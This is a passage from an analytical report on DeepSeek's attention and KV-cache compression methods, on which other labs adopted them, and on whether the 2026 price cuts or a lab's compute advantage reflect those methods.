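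Position needs a separate key because, if RoPE rotated the rebuilt keys, a rotation that depends on distance would come between *q* and *U*. The model would then need a different transformed query for every earlier token. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) proposes an alternative that builds keys and values from products of shorter vectors and can apply the rotation without a separate key.

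The size of the cache follows from the number of values per layer, the number of layers and two bytes per value. The figures for Llama and for V3 as built match those that Zhao and colleagues give:

| Design | Values per layer | Layers | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 with full attention | 32,768 | 61 | 4.0 MB | 512 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B (grouped-query, 8 groups) | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB | 66 GB |
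| V3 with grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 2,048 | 61 | 250 KB | 32 GB |
| V3 as built, with MLA | 576 | 61 | 70 KB | 9 GB |
| V3 with multi-query attention | 256 | 61 | 31 KB | 4 GB |

MLA makes V3's cache 57 times smaller than it would be with full attention. *FengHuang* puts the reduction at up to 10 times, which is too low for a model with V3's dimensions. A lab that already uses grouped-query attention with eight groups would shrink its cache by a factor of only 3.6 by switching to MLA. V3's cache is 7.3 times smaller than Llama's, but a factor of two comes from Llama having twice as many layers.

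Multi-query attention would make the cache even smaller, so the reason to choose MLA is quality. DeepSeek's engineers report that MLA performs about as well as full attention in V3 and that it did better in their earlier tests on V2. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) calls the better result surprising, since the compressed keys and values hold less information than full ones. It suggests that the separate positional key caused the improvement and notes that nobody had published a test of that change alone. Compression alone may therefore slightly reduce quality, with the positional key making up for the loss.

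MLA increases computation during generation, although a survey of the company's methods, *DeepSeek* (2025), also credits it with reducing computation. Each head compares 576 numbers and mixes 512, where full attention would compare 128 and mix 128, so the arithmetic rises from 4.0 to 17 million FLOP per earlier token. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile on an H100, because the chip then performs about 240 operations for each byte it reads, close to its limit of 300. The limit on Nvidia's H20 is only about 37. MLA saves the same amount of memory on both chips, but at peak rates it speeds up attention by a factor of 57 on the H100, which chip restrictions make harder for the company to get, and by about 9 on the H20.

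### Choosing which tokens to read

With MLA, the model still compares each new token with every earlier one. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company introduced in V3.2 in 2025, limits the number of tokens that the main attention step reads. A small component called the indexer first gives every earlier token *s* a score:

score(*s*) = the sum over the indexer's heads of *w* × ReLU(*q* · *k*ₛ)

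Here *q* is a short query that each indexer head computes for the new token, *k*ₛ is a short key for the earlier token, *w* is the head's weight, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention step then reads only a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. The indexer still goes through the entire text, but its comparisons take much less compute. The cache doesn't shrink, because later queries may use any of the tokens, and the indexer's keys take up some extra space.

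*DeepSeek-V4* describes how the engineers then shrank the cache by merging neighboring tokens. Most of V4's layers alternate between two methods:

- **Compressed sparse attention** merges every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. Each entry is a weighted average that also takes in the four tokens before, with weights that the model learns to calculate. An indexer then selects 1,024 entries in V4-Pro, the larger model, or 512 in V4-Flash.
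- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. A million tokens become about 7,800.

All the heads share these entries, and each entry serves as both key and value. Every layer also reads the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby tokens usually matter most and because a token would otherwise have no access to the others in its own unfinished block. In a text of a million tokens, a V4-Pro layer therefore reads about 1,150 entries with the first method and about 7,900 with the second. Storing most of the cache at 8-bit precision nearly halves its size again.

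The engineers estimate that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per generated token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. They count FLOP in FP8 equivalents, so some of the reduction comes from lower-precision numbers rather than fewer operations. They also estimate that V4's cache is about 2% the size of a standard 16-bit grouped-query attention cache, which works out to roughly 5 KB per token for V4-Pro.

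Some quality seems to be lost at extreme lengths. On MRCR, OpenAI's test of finding passages in a long text, V4's accuracy is stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly lower beyond that. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9 but ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3. Anthropic and Google have not published those models' attention designs, so we can't isolate the effect of compression from these scores. V4-Pro's base model also beat V3.2's by 51.5 to 40.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of reasoning over long documents, but V4-Pro is more than twice as large and was trained on better data.

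The engineers concede that keeping many components that had worked in earlier trials made the architecture relatively complex. Another lab would have to reproduce much of that complexity, including new code for a cache whose size varies by layer.

### Sharing one cache among layers

At a million tokens, V4-Pro's indexers themselves require a lot of computation. About 30 layers each score 250,000 entries with 64 queries of 128 numbers, which takes roughly 120 billion FLOP in total per generated token. That is more than the 98 billion needed for the model's active parameters, although the indexers work in 4 bits, where each operation takes fewer resources.

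*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that DeepSeek put into service in September 2026, with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 40 layers. The first two layers use only a sliding window. Of the other 38, just four produce a cache covering the whole text, and the rest reuse the nearest one below them. The engineers give its size as 890 bytes per token, which the published dimensions reproduce exactly:

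- Each entry has 512 numbers in 4 bits, which take 288 bytes with their scaling factors, and an indexer key of 128 numbers, which takes 68. That makes 356 bytes.
- Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token. That makes 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token.
- 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes.

V4.1-Flash's cache takes up 0.89 GB for a million tokens, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. Per token, the cache is 79 times smaller than V3's and 437 times smaller than that of DeepSeek's first model. V4.1-Flash merges fewer tokens into each cache entry than V4, so the reduction since V4 comes from sharing between layers and from 4-bit storage.

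Most layers also reuse an earlier layer's selection without scoring anything themselves. In the upper half of the network, the first indexer scores the whole text and selects a pool of up to 16,384 positions, and later indexers search only this pool. As a result, the FLOP per generated token rise by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, in a count that gives less weight to low-precision operations.

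Another change reduces the computation needed to process a prompt. The upper 20 layers calculate their long-range keys and values directly from the output of layer 20, so nearly all of the prompt can skip the upper half of the network. The model activates 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating a response. DeepSeek's engineers took the idea from YOCO, a 2024 design by a team that included Microsoft researchers.

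V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and V4-Flash solved 54.4%. A model with a tiny cache can therefore perform very well, but these scores are little help in judging how much compression reduces performance, because V4.1-Flash also has almost twice as many parameters, was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, and had much more training on agent tasks. Before post-training, the two models scored almost the same on LongBench-V2 (45.2 and 44.7), well below V4-Pro.

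The engineers also chose to approximate the sliding-window part of a stored cache when it is missing. The software processes only the last 128 tokens in total, whereas an exact reconstruction would have to process 128 tokens for every layer it covers. The engineers describe the loss of quality as negligible, but warn that this shortcut and mistakes in selecting entries could still cause failures in cases they have not tested.

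### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table of numbers in each head. For every new token, the model multiplies the key by the value to form another table of the same size and adds it to the stored one. It later multiplies a query by the stored table to get a result. The work and memory needed per generated token therefore stay constant at any length. Zhao and colleagues mention two methods with this property: Lightning Attention and Mamba-2, the latter from researchers at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon.

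With V3's dimensions, each head's table would hold 128 × 128 numbers, or about 2.1 million per layer across all heads. MLA reaches that size only after about 3,600 tokens, so linear attention would use more memory than MLA in a short conversation and far less in a long one. Linear attention is weaker at exact recall because its running total mixes all the earlier tokens together. A particular name or line of code becomes harder to recover as the text grows.

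Hybrid models therefore keep full attention in some layers and use linear attention or sliding windows in the others. If one layer in four keeps full attention, the cache shrinks to about a quarter of its size but still grows with the length of the text. The full-attention layers can also use MLA, which would reduce the cache of a model like V3 to about 18 KB per token. This design is much simpler than V4's, but its cache is over three times as large as V4-Pro's.

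### Where the savings fall

Compressed attention saves little in ordinary pre-training. The model processes all the tokens of a text at once, so it doesn't need to keep a cache. The texts are also short. V3 was trained mostly on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and at that length comparing tokens takes only about 11% of the training compute that Zhao and colleagues calculated. At 64,000 tokens, the length at which DeepSeek began training V4.1-Flash, full attention would need sixteen times as much compute per token for the comparisons, which is twice what the parameters need. Sparse attention saves training compute at that length, but MLA alone would not.

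Most of the benefit comes when the model generates text, either for users or during reinforcement learning. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and reinforcement learning requires many such attempts at each problem. DeepSeek's engineers found that raising the limit to a million tokens during reinforcement learning further improved V4.1-Flash's results on very long tasks. When their software pauses to update the model, it saves the caches of unfinished answers so that it doesn't have to process the text again.

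Agents benefit most from a stored cache. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and each call adds 5,000 tokens to its context. The model would process about 25 million tokens in total if the provider discarded the cache after every call, but only 500,000 if the provider kept it. However, the agent may wait minutes for a tool or hours for its user, and chip memory is too scarce to hold an idle cache for that long. DeepSeek moves idle caches to solid-state drives and keeps them for at least 72 hours.

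The size of the cache then determines how many drives the provider needs and how quickly a paused agent can resume. At 500,000 tokens, a cache with V3's 70 KB per token would take up 35 GB, while V4.1-Flash's takes up 0.45 GB. Each agent needs its own cache, so a lab that runs ten times as many agents saves ten times as much memory with the same method. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic began to bill cached input tokens at a steep discount to new ones.

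## Which compute-rich labs have adopted these methods?

DeepSeek's papers are public, but few companies publish enough about their own models for an outsider to check whether they use its methods. The best evidence is a technical report that cites a restricted lab for part of a model's design, or published weights whose structure matches a restricted lab's model. Executives' remarks are weaker evidence, and price cuts are weaker still because companies cut prices for many reasons. Based on the best evidence, the closest copy of DeepSeek's design outside China comes from Mistral, a French startup that is not compute-rich.

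### Mistral's version of DeepSeek-V3

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, reports that Mistral adopted the V3 architecture for Mistral Large 3, its flagship of December 2025, but with fewer and larger experts. The dimensions listed by ApX, a third-party catalog of model specifications, bear this out:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
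| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Numbers representing each token | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 128 |
| Numbers in MLA's latent vector | 512 | 512 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 128 |
| Routed experts run per token | 8 | 4 |
| Width of each expert | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 675 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 41 billion |

Two teams are very unlikely to have chosen the same values in the first four rows independently. Mistral halved the number of experts and doubled their width, which left the total size of the routed experts unchanged. If the shared expert is also twice as wide, that would add about 2.6 billion active parameters, most of the difference in the last row. Using fewer, wider experts partly reverses the splitting that Dai and colleagues recommended. Raschka's explanation is that larger experts help a model generate text faster.

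Mistral has continued to adopt DeepSeek's methods. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes Mistral's trillion-parameter model of October 2026 as using MLA with a modified form of DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Each layer reads at most 2,048 selected tokens, and layers share token selections and caches.

Mistral AI trained Large 3 on Nvidia Hopper chips, about 3,000 H200s according to The Decoder. No export control stops Mistral from buying more, but its cluster was much closer in size to the one used for DeepSeek-V3 (2,048 chips) than to xAI's in Memphis (200,000). Mistral had reasons to economize similar to DeepSeek's, so its choice of methods is weak evidence of what a lab with fifty times as many chips would do.

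### What Nvidia took and what it replaced

Nvidia is compute-rich because it designs the chips that other developers are trying to buy. Its Nemotron 3 models are the best-documented case of a compute-rich developer using a restricted lab's methods, though its published training runs are not enormous. The largest model, Ultra, has 55 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the figure for DeepSeek-V3.

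*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites Google's 2017 paper for sparse experts in general and Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek for combining many small experts with shared ones. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which covers the whole model family, cites DeepSeek-V3 and an earlier paper by Gloeckle and colleagues, some of them Meta researchers, for multi-token prediction. This method trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. When the model generates text, the extra predictions serve as a draft that the main model checks in a single pass.

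Nvidia tested multi-token prediction on a model with 8 billion active parameters and found that benchmark scores rose by about 2.4% on average. The usual design trains a separate component for each position ahead, which limits the draft's length to the number of components. Nvidia then made the components share their parameters, so the model can apply the same one repeatedly to draft further ahead. With seven-token drafts, *Nemotron 3 Super* reports an average of 3.45 tokens accepted per check, against 2.70 for DeepSeek-R1.

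Nvidia also uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer is rewarded according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. GRPO saves the compute that older methods use to train a second model to estimate the expected score. Some of Ultra's synthetic training data came from Alibaba's Qwen models, so Nvidia uses restricted labs' finished models as well as their methods.

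The Nvidia team was less satisfied with existing expert layers. *Nemotron 3 Super* criticizes designs that look efficient when counted in FLOP but waste time in practice. When a model serves a few users quickly, the chip spends most of its time reading expert weights from memory. When it serves many users at once, sending tokens between chips becomes the bottleneck. Both costs grow with the length of the list that represents each token. Nvidia's alternative, LatentMoE, compresses that list before sending it to the experts and expands the combined result afterwards. In the team's main comparison the list shrank from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, and the team spent the savings on more experts:

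| | Standard experts | LatentMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 512 |
| Experts run per token | 6 | 22 |
| Numbers sent to experts per token | 24,576 | 22,528 |
| Active parameters | 8.09 billion | 8.02 billion |
| MMLU-Pro score | 48.30% | 52.87% |
| Average coding score | 51.95% | 55.14% |
| Average mathematics score | 78.32% | 80.19% |

Nvidia ran the test, training both models on a trillion tokens with the same settings. It had an obvious interest in the result, but other developers have since used the method in much larger models.

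Nvidia doesn't use MLA. Most of Nemotron's attention-type layers are Mamba-2, which keeps a fixed-size memory, and Ultra has only 12 layers of grouped-query attention, each with two shared key-value heads. Its cache grows by about 12 KB per token, less than a fifth of V3's 70 KB. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports generating text 4.8 times as fast as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an MLA model, on the same type of chip with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, even though Ultra has more active parameters (55 billion against 32 billion). The test is not entirely even, because Nvidia ran its own model with its own serving software and K2.6 with vLLM, an open-source program. Still, a developer with this alternative has little reason to switch to MLA.

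For low-precision training, Nvidia uses its own 4-bit format instead of DeepSeek's 8-bit recipe, which it used as the baseline when it tested 4-bit training. Training in 4-bit caused some problems. By the end of Super's training, 7% of the weight gradients were exactly zero, and in a smaller experiment 4-bit training produced about three times as many zeros as BF16. Ultra's training also diverged, but low precision was probably not the cause, because the model still diverged when engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and switched every tensor to BF16. The loss in those BF16 runs was on average less than 0.4% better than in the 4-bit run.

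### OpenAI, Meta and other American developers

OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek became widely known. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse model with 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. It cites three Google papers for the use of sparse experts. Half of the layers attend only to the most recent 128 tokens, a pattern taken from GPT-3, and every layer uses grouped-query attention. None of the card's 35 references is to a DeepSeek paper.

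That omission is only moderately informative. A company that publishes one model while keeping its best ones closed has good reason to build the public one from well-known parts. The larger gpt-oss model also can't have been OpenAI's most ambitious project, because it took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, fewer than the 2.8 million H800-hours for DeepSeek-V3.

Meta has published models closer to its best work. On its January 2025 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said that DeepSeek had made advances that Meta hoped to implement in its own systems. Llama 4, released about ten weeks later, was Meta's first model family to use sparse experts. Ten weeks is too short to design and train such models, so Meta had probably settled on sparse experts before the call. It could have based that choice on Google's papers, DeepSeek's 2024 papers or its own trials.

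The Meta model that best tests Zuckerberg's remark appeared in October 2026, nearly two years after the call. It is Meta's largest open model, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and Raschka's gallery describes its design in detail. It lacks both of DeepSeek's best-known changes to the transformer, MLA and the shared expert. It uses grouped-query attention instead of MLA, with sliding windows in 46 of its 62 layers. It compresses each token from 8,192 numbers to 4,096 before the experts process it, which resembles Nvidia's LatentMoE. Eight of 256 routed experts run for each token, as in V3, but those numbers are ordinary by now.

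Amazon's Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model released in December 2026, also uses sliding windows, according to Raschka's *Blog and Notes*. So do Google's Gemma 4 models and the 975-billion-parameter Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The American developers that follow DeepSeek's designs more closely are mostly small or work on small models. Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the startup Arcee AI and its partners (Bresnu, Veldurthi and colleagues, 2026), has what Raschka calls a DeepSeek-like expert design. It balances load by adjusting a bias for each expert, as DeepSeek does, but with a different update rule. Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter research model from the chip designer AMD, uses MLA with an added gate.

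The record so far looks like this. Where a developer's own report names no source, the last column gives the closest published match:

| Model | Method | Source credited or closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Small experts plus shared experts | DeepSeek (credited) |
| Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra | Multi-token prediction | Gloeckle and colleagues, DeepSeek (credited) |
| Nemotron 3 family | GRPO | DeepSeek (credited) |
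| Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra | LatentMoE, 4-bit training | Nvidia's own work |
| Nemotron 3 family | Mamba-2 with some grouped-query attention | Dao and Gu for Mamba-2 (credited) |
| gpt-oss-120b | Sparse experts | Google (credited) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4-bit expert weights | Open Compute Project, an industry body (credited) |
| Meta's 816-billion-parameter model | Compressed input to experts | Nvidia (match) |
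| Mistral Large 3 | MLA, sparse experts | DeepSeek-V3 (match) |
| Mistral's trillion-parameter model | MLA, sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3.2 (match) |
| Trinity Large | Small experts with bias balancing | DeepSeek (match) |

Of the five compute-rich developers considered here (Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google), only Nvidia credits DeepSeek, for the expert layout, multi-token prediction and GRPO. None of the five has published a large model that uses DeepSeek's attention mechanism.

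That doesn't mean they put up with large caches. The next table shows how fast the cache grows once a text is longer than any sliding window, with every number stored in 16 bits:

| Model | Cache growth per token |
|---|---|
| Mistral's trillion-parameter model | 83 KB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB |
| Meta's 816-billion-parameter model | 66 KB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 KB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.2 KB |

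Meta's model uses only the older methods, sliding windows and grouped queries, yet its cache grows about as fast as V3's. The compute-rich labs therefore had little to gain from MLA itself. They have more to gain from DeepSeek's 2026 designs. V4.1-Flash's cache grows about twenty times more slowly than Meta's, even before DeepSeek stores it in 4 bits.

DeepSeek's attention methods have spread mainly to other Chinese labs. Raschka's gallery lists DeepSeek Sparse Attention in recent models from Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi, Baidu and Moonshot, and Baidu also uses the heavily compressed attention from V4. Mistral and AMD are exceptions, but most known adopters are under the same export controls as DeepSeek.

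Chinese labs also borrow methods from American companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses expert layers called Stable LatentMoE, after Nvidia's design. Some American companies use whole Chinese models, which gives them all of a model's efficiency methods at once. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, gave Kimi K3 further training to shorten its reasoning. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

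### Independent discovery or copying?

Similar designs are poor evidence of copying when several labs are working on the same problem. In August 2025, OpenAI adapted gpt-oss to 4-bit expert weights during post-training, using the MXFP4 format, and DeepSeek did nearly the same with V4 in April 2026. OpenAI also limited the range of values inside its experts, as DeepSeek later did in V4. DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's publication, or its engineers may have found the same solutions independently. Nobody could tell which from the models alone, and the same caution should apply when an American model resembles a Chinese one.

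Labs sometimes release models with the same method too close together for either to have copied the other. In early April 2026, Google released Gemma 4, which has layers that use a single stored entry as both key and value. DeepSeek released V4, which does the same, later that month. Neither company could have rebuilt a model of that kind in three weeks, though both may have drawn on the same earlier research.

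In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that American companies would soon match DeepSeek's costs through their own steady progress, and wrote that "they won't do this by copying DeepSeek". Later in the same essay, he wrote that labs in both countries would soon apply any of DeepSeek's innovations they had not already discovered. The two statements are compatible if borrowed methods contribute little compared with the labs' own progress. He found DeepSeek's handling of the KV cache particularly innovative, along with the way it pushed sparse experts further than before. Anthropic was presumably least likely to have had these methods already, although his praise doesn't rule out that it had equivalents.

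In the same month, Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Chen was writing about training a model to reason, which has little to do with number formats, experts or caches. His statement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI already had DeepSeek's efficiency methods, though people sometimes cite it for that.

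### The price cuts of 2026

Between late July and the end of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices several times. Each company charges separately for new input, for output and for cache reads, which are input tokens whose keys and values it has already stored. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives the sequence, in dollars per million tokens:

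| Model | Date | Input | Output | Cache read | Cache read as share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 26 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 30 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 21 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 10% |
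| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 | 2.5% |

*The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (insufferable.dev, 2026), an anonymous blog post, argues that both companies copied DeepSeek's cache methods without acknowledgment. Cache-read prices fell 60% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and 80% from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, which the post calls "the proof of the adoption." It offers no technical evidence. An earlier Chinese commentary, *推理成本砍掉一半以上，OpenAI摸着DeepSeek过河* (凤凰网科技, 2026), makes a similar case about OpenAI, based on press reports that the company had more than halved its inference costs, mainly through work on the KV cache. It concedes that OpenAI had published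 no details. It also repeats a rumor that a team spun out of OpenAI had developed a more memory-efficient architecture, which would suggest that the savings did not come from DeepSeek's methods.

The price table supports the argument less than the headline percentages suggest. GPT-6.1 Sol's cache reads cost a fifth of what GPT-5.6 Sol's did, but the price of ordinary input also fell by a factor of 2.5, so only the remaining factor of two is specific to the cache. The price of cache reads for Opus 5.5 fell by a factor of 2.5, which combines a factor of 1.25 for all input with a factor of two for the cache. The steepest cut, to Luna's prices in July, applied equally to input, output and cache reads, and OpenAI made it without replacing the model. A better cache would not explain the equal cut to output prices.

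The dates also rule out V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's most impressive result and the one featured in the blog post. DeepSeek published the design on September 10, nine days after Anthropic cut Fable's cache price and only twelve days before Opus 5.5 came out. V4's methods, public since April, are a more realistic candidate. Labs can change a finished model's attention fairly quickly. Moonshot, for example, converted 24 layers of Kimi K3 to DeepSeek Sparse Attention and released the result about three months after the original.

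Competition explains much of the timing. Woolf describes the two companies as clearly responding to each other, and they released GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 on the same day. Programmers can switch models by changing a setting, so a lower price quickly wins business. DeepSeek, one of the competitors, had priced V4-Flash in April at 14 cents per million input tokens and 0.28 cents for cache reads. OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task shows that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek-V4-Pro without the July price cut. After the cut, Willison (2026) noted in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that Luna was also cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and he switched a demonstration site from Gemini to Luna. Competition from DeepSeek can lower American prices even if no American lab copies its methods.

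Cache reads can make up most of a coding agent's input bill, which gave labs a reason to compete on their price. At Opus 5's prices, input for the earlier example of an agent making 100 tool calls would cost $12.50 for 25 million cached tokens and $2.50 for 500,000 new ones. At Opus 5.5's prices, the total falls from $15 to $7, a cut of 53%, although the price of new input fell by only 20%. Woolf estimates that users save 40–60% overall. A company that wants to attract people who run coding agents can therefore get the most attention by lowering its cache price, whatever the cache costs to run.

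Cheaper serving clearly played a part too. In July, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) described in-house improvements, many made by GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Rewritten kernels, the low-level code that runs on the chips, helped cut serving costs by 20%. A better draft model, which proposes tokens for the main model to check, made token generation over 15% more efficient. The software also adds new material only at the end of an agent's context, so the stored cache stays valid. OpenAI says better request routing "dramatically reduced" costs but gives no figure. It names no outside source for any of these improvements.

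The two quantified gains together make serving about 1.25 × 1.15 ≈ 1.4 times as efficient, but an 80% price cut at the same profit margin needs a factor of five. Lower margins could cover part of the difference. 凤凰网科技 gives OpenAI's gross margin on sales to developers as 39% in early 2026, so each dollar of revenue cost 61 cents to serve. If Luna had the average margin, the two gains would reduce that cost to about 42 cents, still twice the new price of 20 cents for what used to sell for a dollar. The halving of costs claimed in press reports would bring it to about 21 cents if it came on top of these gains, but the reports may describe some of the same improvements. Luna may also have had a much higher margin than average, since it was a small model, or OpenAI may have accepted a loss to win customers.

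Anthropic gave a different kind of explanation, saying that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5". The price of cache reads fell much further than Opus 5.5's other two prices, whereas a smaller model would normally lower all three together. The model could still be smaller, because a lab with a strong large model can train a smaller one to imitate it. Nvidia did this for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where each model learned from the next-larger Nemotron 3 over a trillion tokens.

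Fable 5.1 offers the best evidence of a change in the cache itself. Anthropic cut the price of its cache reads by 75% but kept its input and output prices the same. A smaller cache, cheaper storage for idle caches or sparse attention would explain this pattern, but so would a purely commercial decision to favor agents. If Anthropic did shrink the cache, it could have used DeepSeek's methods, but sliding windows, a hybrid like Nvidia's or a private design would also work. The price cut makes some improvement in caching likely but does not establish its origin.

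### What remains hidden in closed models

Closed releases reveal little about the methods a lab used. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without disclosing its architecture or number of parameters. According to daily.dev's summary of the announcement, Meta did say that the model matched Llama 4 Maverick's performance with less than a tenth of the compute. Maverick already had sparse experts, so they can't explain the reduction, though outsiders could easily have credited DeepSeek with some of it.

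In August, Meta returned to open weights by promising to release those of Muse Spark 1.2 (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). It released the 816-billion-parameter model in October under its Muse license. If the first Muse Spark has the same basic design, Meta achieved a tenfold gain in training efficiency without MLA or DeepSeek's sparse attention.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the architectures of their best models, so outsiders don't know what kind of attention GPT-6.1 Sol or Opus 5.5 uses. Their engineers have very likely read DeepSeek's papers and tested the most promising ideas, since a small trial would use little of their compute. Even a full description of the architectures would not show whether those ideas beat what the labs already had. Lin and Heim's argument that compute-rich labs can use DeepSeek's discoveries to go further depends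 on whether the labs had these methods before DeepSeek published them, which only dated internal records could show.

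## Does the same saving help a lab with more compute more?

Suppose a compute-rich lab adopts a method from a restricted lab's paper, having had no equivalent of its own. Many commentators in early 2025, like CSIS, thought the richer lab could gain more from the method than the lab that invented it. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* argued that DeepSeek's advances made compute more important. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) compared compute to oil. If Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same gasoline, it argued, large oil reserves would have become more valuable.

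A "multiplied boost" of this kind could mean any of three things:

- The richer lab adds more effective compute in absolute terms.
- The ratio between the two labs' effective compute grows.
- The richer lab's lead grows in what its models can do, or in what they are worth.

Assume for now that the method has the same multiplier at every scale, although some methods seem to save more in larger runs.

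### Two labs and one method

Suppose Lab R has 10²⁶ FLOP for its next training run and Lab P has 10²⁵. P discovers a method that makes training three times as efficient, which raises its effective compute to 3 × 10²⁵. R now has only 3.3 times as much compute as P, down from 10 times. P then publishes the method and R adopts it, which raises R's effective compute to 3 × 10²⁶, again 10 times P's.

R gained 2 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP and P gained 2 × 10²⁵. R gained ten times as much only because it started with ten times as much, so the ratio between them is still 10. Anyone asking whether DeepSeek's methods changed the balance between the two groups should compare the ratio before the discovery with the ratio after both sides have adopted the methods. DeepSeek, deciding whether to publish, should compare the ratio of 3.3 if only P has the methods with the ratio of 10 if both do.

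### From compute to capability

More effective compute lowers a model's loss, but with diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this scaling law, where *C* is the training compute in FLOP:

loss = 1070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. The rest is the reducible loss. With the exponent rounded to −0.15, tripling effective compute multiplies the reducible loss by 3⁻⁰·¹⁵ ≈ 0.85, so it falls by about 15% in either lab. If P's reducible loss starts at 100, the example looks like this:

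| Stage | R's effective compute relative to P's | P's reducible loss | R's reducible loss | R's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10x | 100.0 | 70.8 | 29.2 |
| Only P uses the method | 3.3x | 84.8 | 70.8 | 14.0 |
| Both use it | 10x | 84.8 | 60.0 | 24.8 |

P's loss falls by 15 points and R's by 11. Measured this way, the poorer lab gains more and R's lead shrinks slightly.

The answer differs under other measures. In a hypothetical example from Amodei, each tenfold increase in training cost raises the share of coding tasks a model solves by 20 percentage points. A method that makes training three times as efficient would then add about 9.5 points to each lab's score, and R's lead would stay at 20 points.

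R's lead grows if it is measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers a task made up of many independent steps. The longest such task a model can finish with a given chance of success is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step, which is roughly proportional to the reducible loss. If P's model could initially handle ten-hour tasks, R's could handle 14.1-hour tasks. Once both labs use the method, the figures are 11.8 and 16.7 hours, so R's lead has grown from 4.1 hours to 4.9.

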